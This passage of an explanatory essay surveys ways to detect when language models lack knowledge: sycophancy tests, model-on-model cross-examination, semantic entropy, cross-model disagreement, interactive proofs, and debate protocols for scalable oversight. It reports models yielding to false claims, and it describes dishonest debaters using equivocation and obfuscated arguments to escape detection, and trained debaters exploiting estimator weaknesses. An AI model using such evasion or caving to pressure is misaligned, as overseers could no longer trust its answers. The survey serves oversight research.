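| Model | Agreed although the answer was there | Agreed when the answer was missing | How many times as likely when missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.6% | 23.9% | about 40 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 1.1% | 18.2% | about 17 |
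| gpt-oss-120b | 4.7% | 22.0% | about 5 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 49.1% | 92.5% | about 2 |

Agreeing with a false claim was a strong sign that Gemma lacked the answer, but a weak sign for Nemotron. The top two ratios are rough, since each depends on only three replies in the first column. All four probably overstate how well the method works. The model itself had produced the false claim earlier, which made it unusually likely to agree. A model that has the answer in the text it was given should also be harder to talk out of it than one that relies on memory, as a candidate in a viva does. The questioner also has to know that the claim is false, or she cannot tell whether the model gave in or was right to agree.

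Abstention is better evidence where it occurs. When the user insisted, gpt-oss abstained about two-thirds of the time if the passages lacked the answer and 8.3 per cent of the time if they contained it, a ratio of about 8. When the user did not insist, it abstained on about a quarter of the questions whose passages lacked the answer and on only 0.4 per cent of the others, a ratio of roughly 60, though the 0.4 per cent represents just two replies. Insisting therefore made the model abstain more often, but also made it abstain on some questions whose answers were in the passages. An examiner would do better to ask without insisting, accept any abstention, and insist only with models that seldom abstain otherwise. Even that would fail with Nemotron, which abstained in fewer than one reply in a hundred whether or not the user insisted.

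## Do contradictions give an ignorant model away?

Pressing a model until it changes its answer reveals little, because many models also abandon correct answers under pressure. Contradictions seem more promising. If a model gives 1931 as the year a bridge opened and later gives 1934, at least one answer is false, and the examiner can tell this without knowing when the bridge opened. The interviewer in the restaurant experiment had the same advantage when two people drew different layouts of the same room.

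Within one conversation, a model's input includes all its earlier answers, so its new answers can be made to fit them, and an examiner may wait a long time for a contradiction.

### One model cross-examines another

Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, tried to produce such slips automatically. One language model, the examiner, questions another, the examinee, about a single claim the examinee has made. The examiner writes questions to test the claim, and the examinee answers them one at a time. The examiner may then ask follow-up questions, for up to five rounds. Finally, it judges the claim "correct" or "incorrect". If it gives neither verdict, the claim counts as rejected.

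In one example, the examinee claimed that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. The examiner asked who the god of marriage is, who Zeus's wife is, and whether Hera has anything to do with marriage. The examinee answered that Hymenaeus is the god of marriage and that Hera is the goddess of marriage and Zeus's wife. After a follow-up about Hymenaeus, the examiner rejected the original claim.

The researchers took 1,000 factual questions from each of four collections. In one setting, ChatGPT played both parts, with different instructions for each. Precision is the share of rejected claims that were false, and recall is the share of false claims that the examiner rejected. The table gives results based on the majority verdict of three examinations. It also covers two simpler methods: asking the model whether it is sure, and telling it beforehand to answer "I don't know" if it is not.

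| Questions | Cross-examination: precision | Cross-examination: recall | "Are you sure?": precision | "Are you sure?": recall | "I don't know": precision | "I don't know": recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 86.6% | 75.8% | 82.3% | 25.2% | 49.1% | 52.4% |
| TriviaQA | 84.5% | 80.8% | 79.9% | 17.9% | 48.7% | 66.5% |
| Natural Questions | 82.3% | 76.1% | 85.2% | 29.1% | 62.5% | 60.7% |
| PopQA | 87.0% | 84.0% | 78.4% | 35.7% | 70.0% | 61.1% |

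These scores were good at the time, but they are out of date, since the models are from 2022 and early 2023. About 81 per cent of ChatGPT's claims on LAMA were true, so the figures imply that the examiner rejected roughly 3 per cent of the true claims and 76 per cent of the false ones. It was therefore about 27 times as likely to reject a false claim as a true one. On PopQA, where it rejected about 15 per cent of the true claims, the ratio was nearer 6.

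It is less clear that the follow-up questions are responsible, though Cohen and colleagues think they are. With GPT-3 in both roles, removing the follow-ups lowered the F1 score (a kind of average of precision and recall) from 78.0 to 68.3 on Natural Questions. But the 78.0 comes from a majority vote over three examinations, and a single examination with follow-ups scored 68.5. The three examinations differ because their follow-ups are sampled randomly, so the version without follow-ups was presumably a single examination too. If so, follow-ups added 0.2 to 3.9 points to a single examination of GPT-3 or LLaMA-7B, and most of the gain came from examining the same claim three times.

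More important than the exact scores, the method can miss a false claim when the examinee's further answers are false but consistent with it. The researchers read 96 of the examinations, and in about 80 per cent of those where the examiner had accepted a false claim, the examinee had given it further false answers. One examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight corners. Asked how many corners an octahedron has, it answered eight again and added that three edges meet at each. An octahedron has six corners, with four edges meeting at each. Both of the examinee's answers are true of a cube, so they don't contradict each other.

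ChatGPT rejected between 87 and 99 per cent of the false claims that the researchers had told it to make up, such as one that placed Fontenay in Antarctica, compared with 76 to 84 per cent of its own mistakes. That makes sense if contradictions appear mainly when the model can answer some other question correctly, which a model ignorant of the subject may be unable to do.

### Asking again in a fresh session

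In these tests, the model can see its original claim when it answers, and some models agree with any statement attributed to them. An examiner can avoid this by asking the same question several times, each time in a new session. This is like questioning witnesses separately, which the theory of interactive proofs formalizes, except that every witness is the same model.

The answers can differ because the model draws its words at random. The model in the earlier example admits one time in ten that it does not know a birthday and otherwise gives a random date. Asked in ten fresh sessions, it would typically give nine dates, nearly all different, and admit ignorance once. A model that had learned the birthday would give the same date nearly every time. By repeating the question, an examiner can therefore roughly estimate the model's probabilities, which is not possible from a single answer.

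In the smallest version of this check, Kalai and colleagues had models answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. With more than two answers, the examiner needs to measure how much they disagree. Counting different sentences would overstate the disagreement, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solve this by grouping the answers by meaning before measuring their spread. They aim to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change through random sampling alone. When asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, for instance, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a different one.

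The procedure starts by sampling several answers to the same question. A language model then compares them and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If *P*(*c*) is the probability that an answer has meaning *c*, the semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ *P*(*c*) ln *P*(*c*)

with the sum running over all the groups. The full method works out *P*(*c*) from the probabilities of the tokens. A simpler version, for models whose developers do not reveal those, uses the share of the sampled answers that fall into each group, and performs about as well.

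Suppose an examiner asks a model ten times when the bridge opened and gets five different years:

| Year given | Answers | *P*(*c*) | −*P*(*c*) ln *P*(*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.367 |
| 1934 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| 1928 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| 1926 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| 1937 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |

The entropy is the sum of the last column, about 1.47. Ten different years would give the highest value for ten answers, ln 10, or about 2.30. If all ten answers give 1931, in whatever words, there is one group with a probability of 1, and the entropy is 0 because ln 1 is 0. The examiner chooses a threshold and distrusts any answer whose entropy is above it.

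The test used a statistic called AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. A method no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed from the exact wording. With semantic entropy, then, the wrong answer had the lower entropy in about one comparison in five, so the model seemed more certain of it than of the right one. The models were versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, which are now old.

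The method also works on longer texts. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 little-known people. The researchers' program split these into 150 claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and had GPT-4 answer each question three more times. Variation among the answers identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

But sorting by meaning can go wrong. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The program treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post by the researchers' group at Oxford, describes the opposite error, in which the program treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which of the two encephalitis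 inflames. According to the post, the method takes very roughly ten times as much computation as generating a single answer.

### Errors that never vary

The ten identical answers about the bridge have an entropy of 0 even if they are wrong and it opened in 1933. Farquhar acknowledged this in a University of Oxford announcement (2024): "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

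Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how serious the problem is. They took each model's most likely answer to a question and drew 15 more at random. They counted a wrong answer as a self-consistent error if all 15 others had the same meaning as it, and as an inconsistent error if any of them differed.

They then compared models of different sizes, from 3 to 72 billion parameters in the Qwen series and from 1 to 70 billion in the Llama series. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. So as models in these two series grow, a larger share of their remaining errors are ones that repeating the question cannot reveal.

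Semantic entropy scored an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors. In six of eight tests on self-consistent errors, it scored below 0.5, which is worse than chance. This can happen because the model's correct answers sometimes vary while its self-consistent errors hardly do, so the errors look more certain.

This result is partly true by definition, because the researchers selected errors that did not vary, and a method that measures variation was bound to miss them. The other methods' poor results are more informative. Using the probability the model gave to its own words scored between 0.46 and 0.63, and asking the model whether its answer was true scored between 0.53 and 0.75. Asking the model directly therefore also tends to miss the errors that repeated questioning misses.

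### Asking a different model

A self-consistent error need not be an error that every model makes. When Qwen2.5-14B made one, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake only 9.6 per cent of the time. Tan and colleagues therefore brought in a second model. They already had a probe, which is a small program trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether an answer is wrong. They now gave the answer to a second model to read, trained another probe on that model's activity, and combined the two:

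score = (1 − *λ*) × (first model's probe) + *λ* × (second model's probe)

where *λ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the second model gets. With the probes trained on one set of questions and tested on another, AUROC on self-consistent errors had been between 0.69 and 0.79. Adding the second model raised it to between 0.79 and 0.88. In one comparison of possible checkers for a small Qwen model, the best *λ* was 0.85 for a large Llama model and 1.00 for a large Qwen model. With the large Qwen model, then, the best policy was to ignore the internal signs of the model that had given the answer.

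Two studies from 2026 get some of the same benefit without training a probe. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) compared a model's answers with one another and with those of other models. To keep the total at ten answers, they took two from each of five models instead of ten from one. Among the answers on which a model varied least, the wrong ones disagreed more with the other models' answers than the right ones did. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, combining the two comparisons raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58, still not far above chance, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

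The method works best when a question has one right answer. Good summaries of the same article can differ a great deal, and the method counts these differences as a warning.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have the second model read the first model's answer instead of writing its own, and measure how improbable each token is under the second model. In their example, Llama-3-8B wrongly gave 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and Qwen2.5-7B assigned that token a low probability. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, this measure reached a mean AUROC of 0.73, against 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty.

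The surprise score takes little computation, because reading an answer takes much less than writing one. But Gorbett and Jana got better results on all four of their tests when they had the second model answer the question too and checked whether the two answers matched. The difference was largest on school mathematics problems, where the matching method scored 0.90 and the surprise score 0.62. The surprise score also failed when the two models had similar gaps in their knowledge. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B's answers to trivia questions, the result fell to 0.42, although Mistral's own uncertainty scored 0.85 on the same questions.

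### When models share their mistakes

Everything therefore depends on how often a second model makes the same mistake as the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the arithmetic. If two models accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the false claims they see, and *ρ* is the correlation between their mistakes, the share that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

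Suppose one model accepts 10 per cent of false claims and the other 5 per cent. If their mistakes are independent, both accept only 0.5 per cent, so the pair is an excellent safeguard. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.3, the figure rises to about 2.5 per cent. At worst, the weaker model accepts every false claim that the better one accepts, so the figure is 5 per cent and adding the weaker model catches no more false claims.

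Choosing a checker from a different developer may do little to reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another way of reading the verdicts, the share rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. Much of the overlap comes from the first term in the formula, which depends only on the models' accuracy. For an examiner choosing a checker, accuracy therefore matters more than the developer.

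Adding more models helps less when their errors are correlated. If the errors of every pair of *n* models have correlation *ρ*, the average of the models' estimates is worth *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 for small models making rough numerical estimates. At that correlation, thirty estimates are worth about 1.65 independent ones, and adding more could not raise this above 1.7. Adding examiners made vivas much more reliable because the examiners' errors were largely independent.

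Better-known models are not clearly more independent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82. By the same formula, the three together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some of that correlation may come from events nobody could have foreseen, but the study puts the usual correlation for human forecasters at only 0.1 to 0.3.

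When two models both get a question wrong, they tend to give the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, on questions about Colombian law, the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both failed 14 questions and picked the same wrong option on ten of them, about twice as often as expected by chance. The result for Claude Haiku 4.5 was similar. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 picked the same wrong option on six of the twelve questions they both failed, which could be chance.

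These figures are compatible with the 9.6 per cent that Tan and colleagues found, because they measure different things. The 9.6 per cent covers every self-consistent error by the first model, including those where the second model was right. The higher figures cover only questions that both models got wrong. They also come from multiple-choice tests, which offer only a few wrong answers, whereas a model asked an open question about a bridge can give any year.

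### What agreement is worth

Ding also tested how much a model's agreement with itself should reassure an examiner. GPT-4.1 answered each science question 50 times, and on 77 per cent of the questions at least 80 per cent of its answers agreed. Its majority answer was right on 52 per cent of these high-agreement questions, compared with 48 per cent of all the questions. High agreement therefore raised the odds that the model was right by a factor of only about 1.2.

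Agreement was worth more from a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, when it wrote out its reasoning first. Its majority answers were right 58 per cent of the time overall and 72 per cent when agreement was high, which multiplies the odds by about 1.9. The examiner therefore needs to know how a particular model behaves before she can interpret its consistency. (A few of the questions may have had a wrong answer in the key, so the true figures could be somewhat better.)

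Some of the agreement between repeated answers had little to do with scientific knowledge. When Ding reordered the options of 48 questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same under every ordering for only 56 per cent of them, and the smaller model's for 35 per cent. When a question is asked fifty times in the same form, the answers can agree partly because the model tends to choose a particular letter, such as B.

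Contradictions are stronger evidence because they can prove an error. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both has made a mistake, which can be detected without knowing any arithmetic. Two models that accept both claims share a mistake. But a model that accepts "larger" and rejects "smaller" is also wrong, and its answers are as consistent as those of a model that is right.

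The second kind of error limits what such checks can prove. On three of the sets of claims, between 8 and 37 per cent of what a typical pair of models jointly accepted was false, but shared contradictions could establish only that at least 2 to 11 per cent was false. Probes trained for consistency between the two claims contradicted themselves less, so the checks missed even more of their errors. A developer who trains a model to be consistent without making it more accurate therefore makes its ignorance harder to detect.

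*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a report on using many models for the same software task, describes agreement between models as "weak evidence of correctness" and disagreement as strong evidence that something "deserves a look". In that project, a faulty translation had already passed its checks and was discovered only because somebody tried a second model to save money and the two models disagreed.

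When answers disagree, the examiner still has to find out which one is right, and a vote is a poor way to do it. On the Colombian law questions, at least one of fifteen models had the right answer 98.4 per cent of the time, but the majority was right only 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. Picking out the right answer took someone who could look up the law.

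## What does the mathematics of interactive proof say about a witness who can always answer?

Since 1985, computer scientists have studied a witness, called the prover, who is harder to question than any language model. The prover has unlimited computing power, always has an answer and may lie. The questioner, called the verifier, has limited time but can toss coins, so the prover cannot foresee her questions. The rules for their exchange count as an interactive proof if an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement and no prover can convince her of a false one, except with a small probability.

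The verifier can still catch him, even when there is only one prover and he remembers everything he has said.

### One lie that needs another

*Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* (Babai, Fortnow and Lund, 1991) describes a way for a verifier to check a sum that she has no time to compute. The sum is the total of a formula's values over every way of setting its variables to 0 or 1. With fifty variables, that means adding about a quadrillion values.

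The polynomial *h*(*x*, *y*) = *xy* + 1 shows the method. When *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1, its four values are 1, 1, 1 and 2, so the total is 5, but the prover claims 6.

| What the verifier asks for or works out | Truth | Prover's version |
|---|---|---|
| The total | 5 | 6 |
| A formula for the total over *y*, leaving *x* open | *x* + 2 | 2*x* + 2 |
| The value of that formula at a random *x*, say 10 | 12 | 22 |
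| A formula for *h*(10, *y*), leaving *y* open | 10*y* + 1 | 20*y* + 1 |
| The value of that formula at a random *y*, say 7 | 71 | 141 |

The prover cannot give the true formula *x* + 2, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 5, not the 6 he claimed. He needs a false formula whose values add up to 6. That formula commits him to 22 at the next step, so he needs another false formula. At the end the verifier works out *h*(10, 7) herself, gets 71 and rejects the claim.

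The witness escapes detection only if a random number falls where his false formula agrees with the true one. Two different straight-line formulas agree at one point at most, so if the questioner picks each number at random from 100, his chance of escaping is at most 1 per cent per round, or 2 per cent over the two rounds. With fifty variables, she needs only fifty rounds.

This kind of interactive proof is a form of probing, since each question depends on the previous answer, and every reply is fluent. It works because each false answer forces the prover to give another about something simpler, until the verifier reaches a question she can settle herself. A language model that gives a false date for a bridge isn't forced toward simpler claims. It can add a false architect and a false mayor, and the examiner may never reach anything she can calculate.

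### Two provers in separate rooms

In *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*, Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988) added a second prover. The two provers can agree on any strategy beforehand, but once the questioning starts, they cannot communicate, and neither can hear what the verifier asks the other. Ben-Or and colleagues compare them to two suspects who have prepared a joint alibi and whom the police then question in separate rooms.

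They were mainly interested in cryptography and left open whether two provers can prove more than one can. A single prover can convince the verifier of anything a computer could decide with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took (the class PSPACE). Babai and colleagues showed that two provers can convince her of any statement that has a proof, even an exponentially long one (the class NEXP). NEXP is apparently far larger than PSPACE, and a third prover would not let them prove more.

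A single prover can make his later answers depend on the earlier questions. With two provers, the verifier can ask one of them all her questions, then ask the other one of those questions, chosen at random. The second prover does not know the other questions, so he cannot adjust his answer to fit them.

### One clause and one variable

*AM with Multiple Merlins* (Aaronson, Impagliazzo and Moshkovitz, 2014) sets out a standard example of how much this separation helps. It uses a logical formula made of clauses such as "*p* or *q* or not *r*", each of which is satisfied if at least one of its three parts holds. Two provers, Alice and Bob, claim to have a way to set each variable to true or false so that every clause is satisfied.

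The verifier picks a clause at random and asks Alice for the values of its three variables, then picks one of those variables at random and asks Bob for its value. Alice and Bob pass if Alice's values satisfy the clause and Bob's value matches hers.

Suppose that every possible set of values violates at least 10 per cent of the clauses, so the claim is false. Bob hears only the name of a variable, so he may as well have fixed a list of values in advance. At least one time in ten, the verifier picks a clause that his list violates. Say the clause is "*p* or *q* or not *r*", and his list makes *p* false, *q* false and *r* true. Alice cannot give the same values, because they fail the clause. Her best policy, as *Playing Games with Multiple Access Channels* (2019) points out, is to change one value and hope the verifier does not ask Bob about it. If she changes *p*, the verifier asks him about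 *p* one time in three. Each round therefore catches them with a probability of at least

1/10 × 1/3 = 1/30

and a hundred rounds catch them with a probability of at least 1 − (29/30)¹⁰⁰, or about 97 per cent. Alice and Bob may even confer between rounds, because the 1/30 applies to each new pair of questions whatever happened before. The verifier should not hand over all hundred pairs at once, though, since the known guarantee is then weaker.

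A single prover who sees both questions always passes. He makes up three values that satisfy the clause, then repeats one of them. He can do this without looking at the rest of the formula.

The game also detects when a satisfying list exists but Bob doesn't have it. The calculation depends only on the list he has, so if that list violates a tenth of the clauses, he and Alice still fail at least one round in thirty on average.

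### Fresh sessions as separate rooms

An examiner can turn one language model into two provers by opening a fresh session. Following the game, she would ask for a full account in one session (when the bridge opened, who designed it, who cut the ribbon) and for a single detail in the other, as Vrij's interviewers did with people who claimed to have had lunch together. Asking the same question in both sessions is a weaker test, because Alice and Bob can agree in advance on an answer to any question they will both hear. Two copies of a model have the same training, which works like such an agreement, so a self-consistent error survives repetition. Aaronson and colleagues prove that extra provers add little power if the verifier chooses their questions independently, so the questions have to overlap without either prover knowing where.

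*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the idea of a fresh session. The verifier saves a model's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another. The second answer cannot depend on the first question, so one model can do the work of several separated provers, and the verifier need not assume that any model is honest. The guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere that the verifier does not restore.

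Guan and colleagues tested their method on calculations that called a program for recognising handwritten digits up to 67 million times. The verifier needed to repeat a median of about 76 of those calls to have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a wrong result. After a one-time preparation, checking the largest calculation took an eighth as long as doing it directly. The method works only for calculations whose result stays the same even if a small share of the calls return wrong answers.

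The clause game differs from questioning a model in fresh sessions because the game's verifier has a formula that lists every condition the values must meet. Values that are consistent and satisfy every clause are correct by definition. Nobody has such a list for the history of a bridge, so a false story passes if the model tells it the same way in every session.

The assumption that a false claim violates 10 per cent of the clauses is also generous. If Bob's list violated one clause in a thousand, a hundred rounds would catch the pair only about 3 per cent of the time. The PCP theorem shows how to rewrite a logical formula so that any false claim violates many clauses. An examiner cannot rewrite a historical account this way, and a model's account may contain a single false detail.

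### Cross-examining an earlier copy

Some AI safety researchers want to use two models to help a person judge answers she could not work out herself. In a debate, the models argue for opposing answers and the person decides which model has won. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests on physics questions in which people played both the debaters and the judges. Dishonest debaters often got away with using a word in one sense early and in another sense later.

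Suppose a debater argues that the town swimming pool is a public good, because the pool is public and anything public is open to people who do not pay. If his opponent challenges the claim that the pool is public, he says "public" meant paid for by the council. If she challenges the claim that anything public is open to people who do not pay, he says "public" meant open to everyone free of charge. Each claim is true under one meaning, but no single meaning makes both true.

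Barnes and Christiano's remedy is cross-examination. When a model makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of the model, which the opponent may question later. The copy does not know which part of the argument is under attack, so it cannot choose whichever meaning is convenient. The opponent can attack the claim that a consistent answer makes false, or show the judge both answers if they are inconsistent. People cannot be copied, so in the human debates a teammate who had seen the discussion only up to the original statement could answer instead.

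In theory, cross-examination expands the class of problems that debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, the same expansion that Babai and colleagues found in going from one prover to two. But this result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and so can always find the mistake in an opponent's argument.

### Errors that nobody can find

Real debaters are limited, and Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, in which both sides know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the faulty step.

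RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, illustrates the problem. Quick tests show that it is not prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. A dishonest debater who says it is prime can pick some number *X* and claim that there is no factor below *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but his opponent does not know which. If she challenges one at random, he splits that range in two and repeats the move.

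A judge could probably see through this example, since proving that the quick tests work is much easier than finding the factors. The physics debates were more worrying because Barnes and Christiano could construct a similar argument for every physics question they had been studying. The debater picks a related claim that has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues that the claim is true and supports the answer, and then repeats the process with other claims. He doesn't need to know which of his claims are false.

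A questioner who looks for a weak reply will not find one. If one of an argument's thousand steps is wrong, checking twenty at random finds it only 2 per cent of the time. Otherwise the argument looks sound. Requiring a debater to write out every step can avoid this problem. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) discusses a protocol in which one model states how probable the next step of a calculation is, and its opponent can object at any point and have the verifier judge only that step. But a complete argument may be enormously long.

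### Asking for probabilities

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) proposed a partial answer that does not require the opponent to find the error. The prover splits a claim into smaller claims, and the opponent, called the estimator, assigns each one a probability. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it considers too high or too low and splits that one. After several rounds, a person judges the last small claim. The prover gains only if it correctly identifies which way the estimator was wrong, and it gains more for larger errors.

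Suppose a prover splits a false claim into ten smaller ones, nine true and one false, and neither side can tell which is false. In an ordinary debate, the opponent has to pick the false one and has a one in ten chance of doing so. After three such splits, her chance of reaching the error is one in a thousand. An estimator can instead say that each claim is 90 per cent likely to be true after the first split, 99 per cent after the second and 99.9 per cent after the third. The prover cannot show that any of these figures is far off, because it cannot locate the error either.

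An honest prover can win only if it can answer every smaller claim it uses and its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of those claims barely affect the conclusion. Suppose the claim is that most of 99 studies support a drug. If 66 do, critics would have to overturn 17 of them, about a quarter, to reverse the result, but if only 50 do, overturning one is enough. The protocol rejects fragile arguments even when they are correct. This is safe, but it rules out many mathematical proofs, because a single bad step can invalidate them.

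The guarantee against dishonest provers holds on average, not for each question. The computation the estimator may need grows exponentially with the number of claims in each split. Three of the authors found and corrected an error in an earlier version of the main theorem.

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) removed the restriction to averages for the same class of stable problems. The opponent in their debate can win by showing that an argument is too fragile. Otherwise it picks a smaller claim at random and pursues it. If 66 of 99 studies are said to support the drug but most of the 99 do not, a random choice among the 66 finds a false claim about a quarter of the time. With similar splits, the chance of picking a false claim in all three rounds is about 1 in 64. The debate therefore has to run many times, but that is still far less work than checking nearly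 a million small claims.

### Trying debate with models

These theorems show that honesty wins if the debaters play well, but not that training will produce such debaters. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models to play prover-estimator games. The models learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator or settled into exchanges that conveyed no useful information.

Simpler debates have done better. The usual comparison is with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be wrong, much as a chatbot does when someone questions it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate beat consultancy once the judge was capable enough, for example when Claude Opus 4.6 argued and Opus 4.5 judged. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate's advantage on programming problems shrank when a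 larger model judged, because the larger judge did better with a single adviser. Human judges may gain more from debate than weak models do, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Debaters in that study were told not to concede, so a model defending a false statement had to keep arguing for all three rounds.

Most people who question a chatbot have no opposing model to help them. For this situation, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes that the questioner ignore how persuasive the chatbot is and accept a claim only if it passes a series of checks, each with a known limit on how often it lets a false claim through.

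## Which questions expose ignorance even when every answer is fluent?

A person questioning a chatbot alone can ask questions whose answers she can check. If she asks about a painter she has just made up, she can judge the reply without knowing anything about art, because any account of the painter's work is false. She can also ask for things that are easy to verify afterwards. Both kinds of question lower *q*, the chance that an ignorant reply passes, and she does not have to wait for an obvious mistake.

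### Made-up names among real ones

A foil is a made-up name or item placed among real ones to see whether the respondent claims to know it. In 2003, the psychologist Delroy Paulhus and three colleagues published a test for people that uses foils, called the over-claiming technique. Respondents rate how familiar they are with 150 names and terms, one in five of which is made up. The science items, for instance, include both plate tectonics, which is real, and "plates of parallax", which is a foil.

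Claiming to know a real item is a hit, and claiming to know a foil is a false alarm. Suppose Anna claims 84 of the 120 real items and 6 of the 30 foils. Her hit rate, *H*, is 0.70 and her false-alarm rate, *F*, is 0.20. Ben claims 108 real items and 21 foils, so his *H* is 0.90 and his *F* is 0.70. On the real items alone, Ben looks better informed. But Anna is 3.5 times as likely to claim an item that exists as one that doesn't, and Ben only 1.3 times. A standard way to combine the two rates is

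*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Anna scores about 1.4 and Ben about 0.8. Ben need not be lying. Someone who once heard the word "parallax" may sincerely feel that he has met the phrase.

### Invented papers and obscure ones

In an experiment separate from their three-turn conversations, Fan and colleagues gave language models a similar test. They wrote 350 short questions, including some about invented artworks and research papers and some about real but obscure ones. The obscure papers had fewer than 50 citations, and the obscure artworks were by lesser-known artists who had shown them in local galleries. One question asked which gallery represents an invented artwork, "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" by Aisha K. Belmonte. Another asked for the dimensions of a real one, "Surface 6" by Abir Karmakar. Questions about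 invented and obscure items used the same templates, so that differences in the results would come from the items.

The models abstained more often on the invented items and tended to guess about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title usually matches nothing consistent in the training text, whereas a real paper with six citations has left a few traces, which may be enough to prompt a guess but not to get it right. Reasoning before answering made GPT-5.2 abstain much more, especially on obscure items, but tended to make the DeepSeek models abstain less.

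A model has to detect that a name is unfamiliar in order to decline a question about an invented painting. The name "Surface 6" may be familiar, so the model has to detect that it never learned the painting's dimensions. A model that is good at detecting unfamiliar names can still guess the size of a painting whose name is familiar.

Passing a foil test is therefore weak evidence that a model knows obscure facts. GPT-5-nano classified only 0.5 per cent of the invented microbes described earlier, but that rate does not show how often it guesses about real species it knows almost nothing about. If it guessed about half of those, an answer about one would multiply the odds that it knows the species by 2, rather than the 200 implied by the 0.5 per cent rate.

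Failing a foil test is much more informative than passing one. If a model names the gallery that holds "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", an invented title, it has made something up, and the examiner can tell without checking the answer. She should search for the title first, since an invented one sometimes turns out to exist. To learn how a model handles obscure facts, she has to ask about real ones and look up the answers.

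She can also make a foil harder to spot by putting it inside a longer question, such as which river flows through the birthplace of the architect of an invented bridge. *HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains 889 questions with two to five steps each, one of which cannot be completed. Just over half contain a false premise. The others ask for something nobody knows or leave out necessary context. The ten models tested could search an old copy of Wikipedia and were not told that they could decline to answer.

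The best model, Qwen3.5-397B, declined or challenged the question for the right reason 42.9 per cent of the time. It did so 55.4 per cent of the time when the flaw was in the last step, but only about 30 per cent when the flaw came first or in the middle. All ten models scored highest on false premises, from 17.1 to 59.0 per cent. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning, which may have lowered the scores. Nine of the ten models did worse with search.

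### Taking the right answer away

An examiner who knows the answer to a question can offer a model only wrong answers and see whether it picks one. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues did this in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (October 2026), using 194 questions drawn from research on the Arctic. Each question came in two versions. One offered the right answer, three wrong answers and the option "I abstain from answering". The other replaced the right answer with a fourth wrong one. Eight models answered each version three times, at high reasoning effort.

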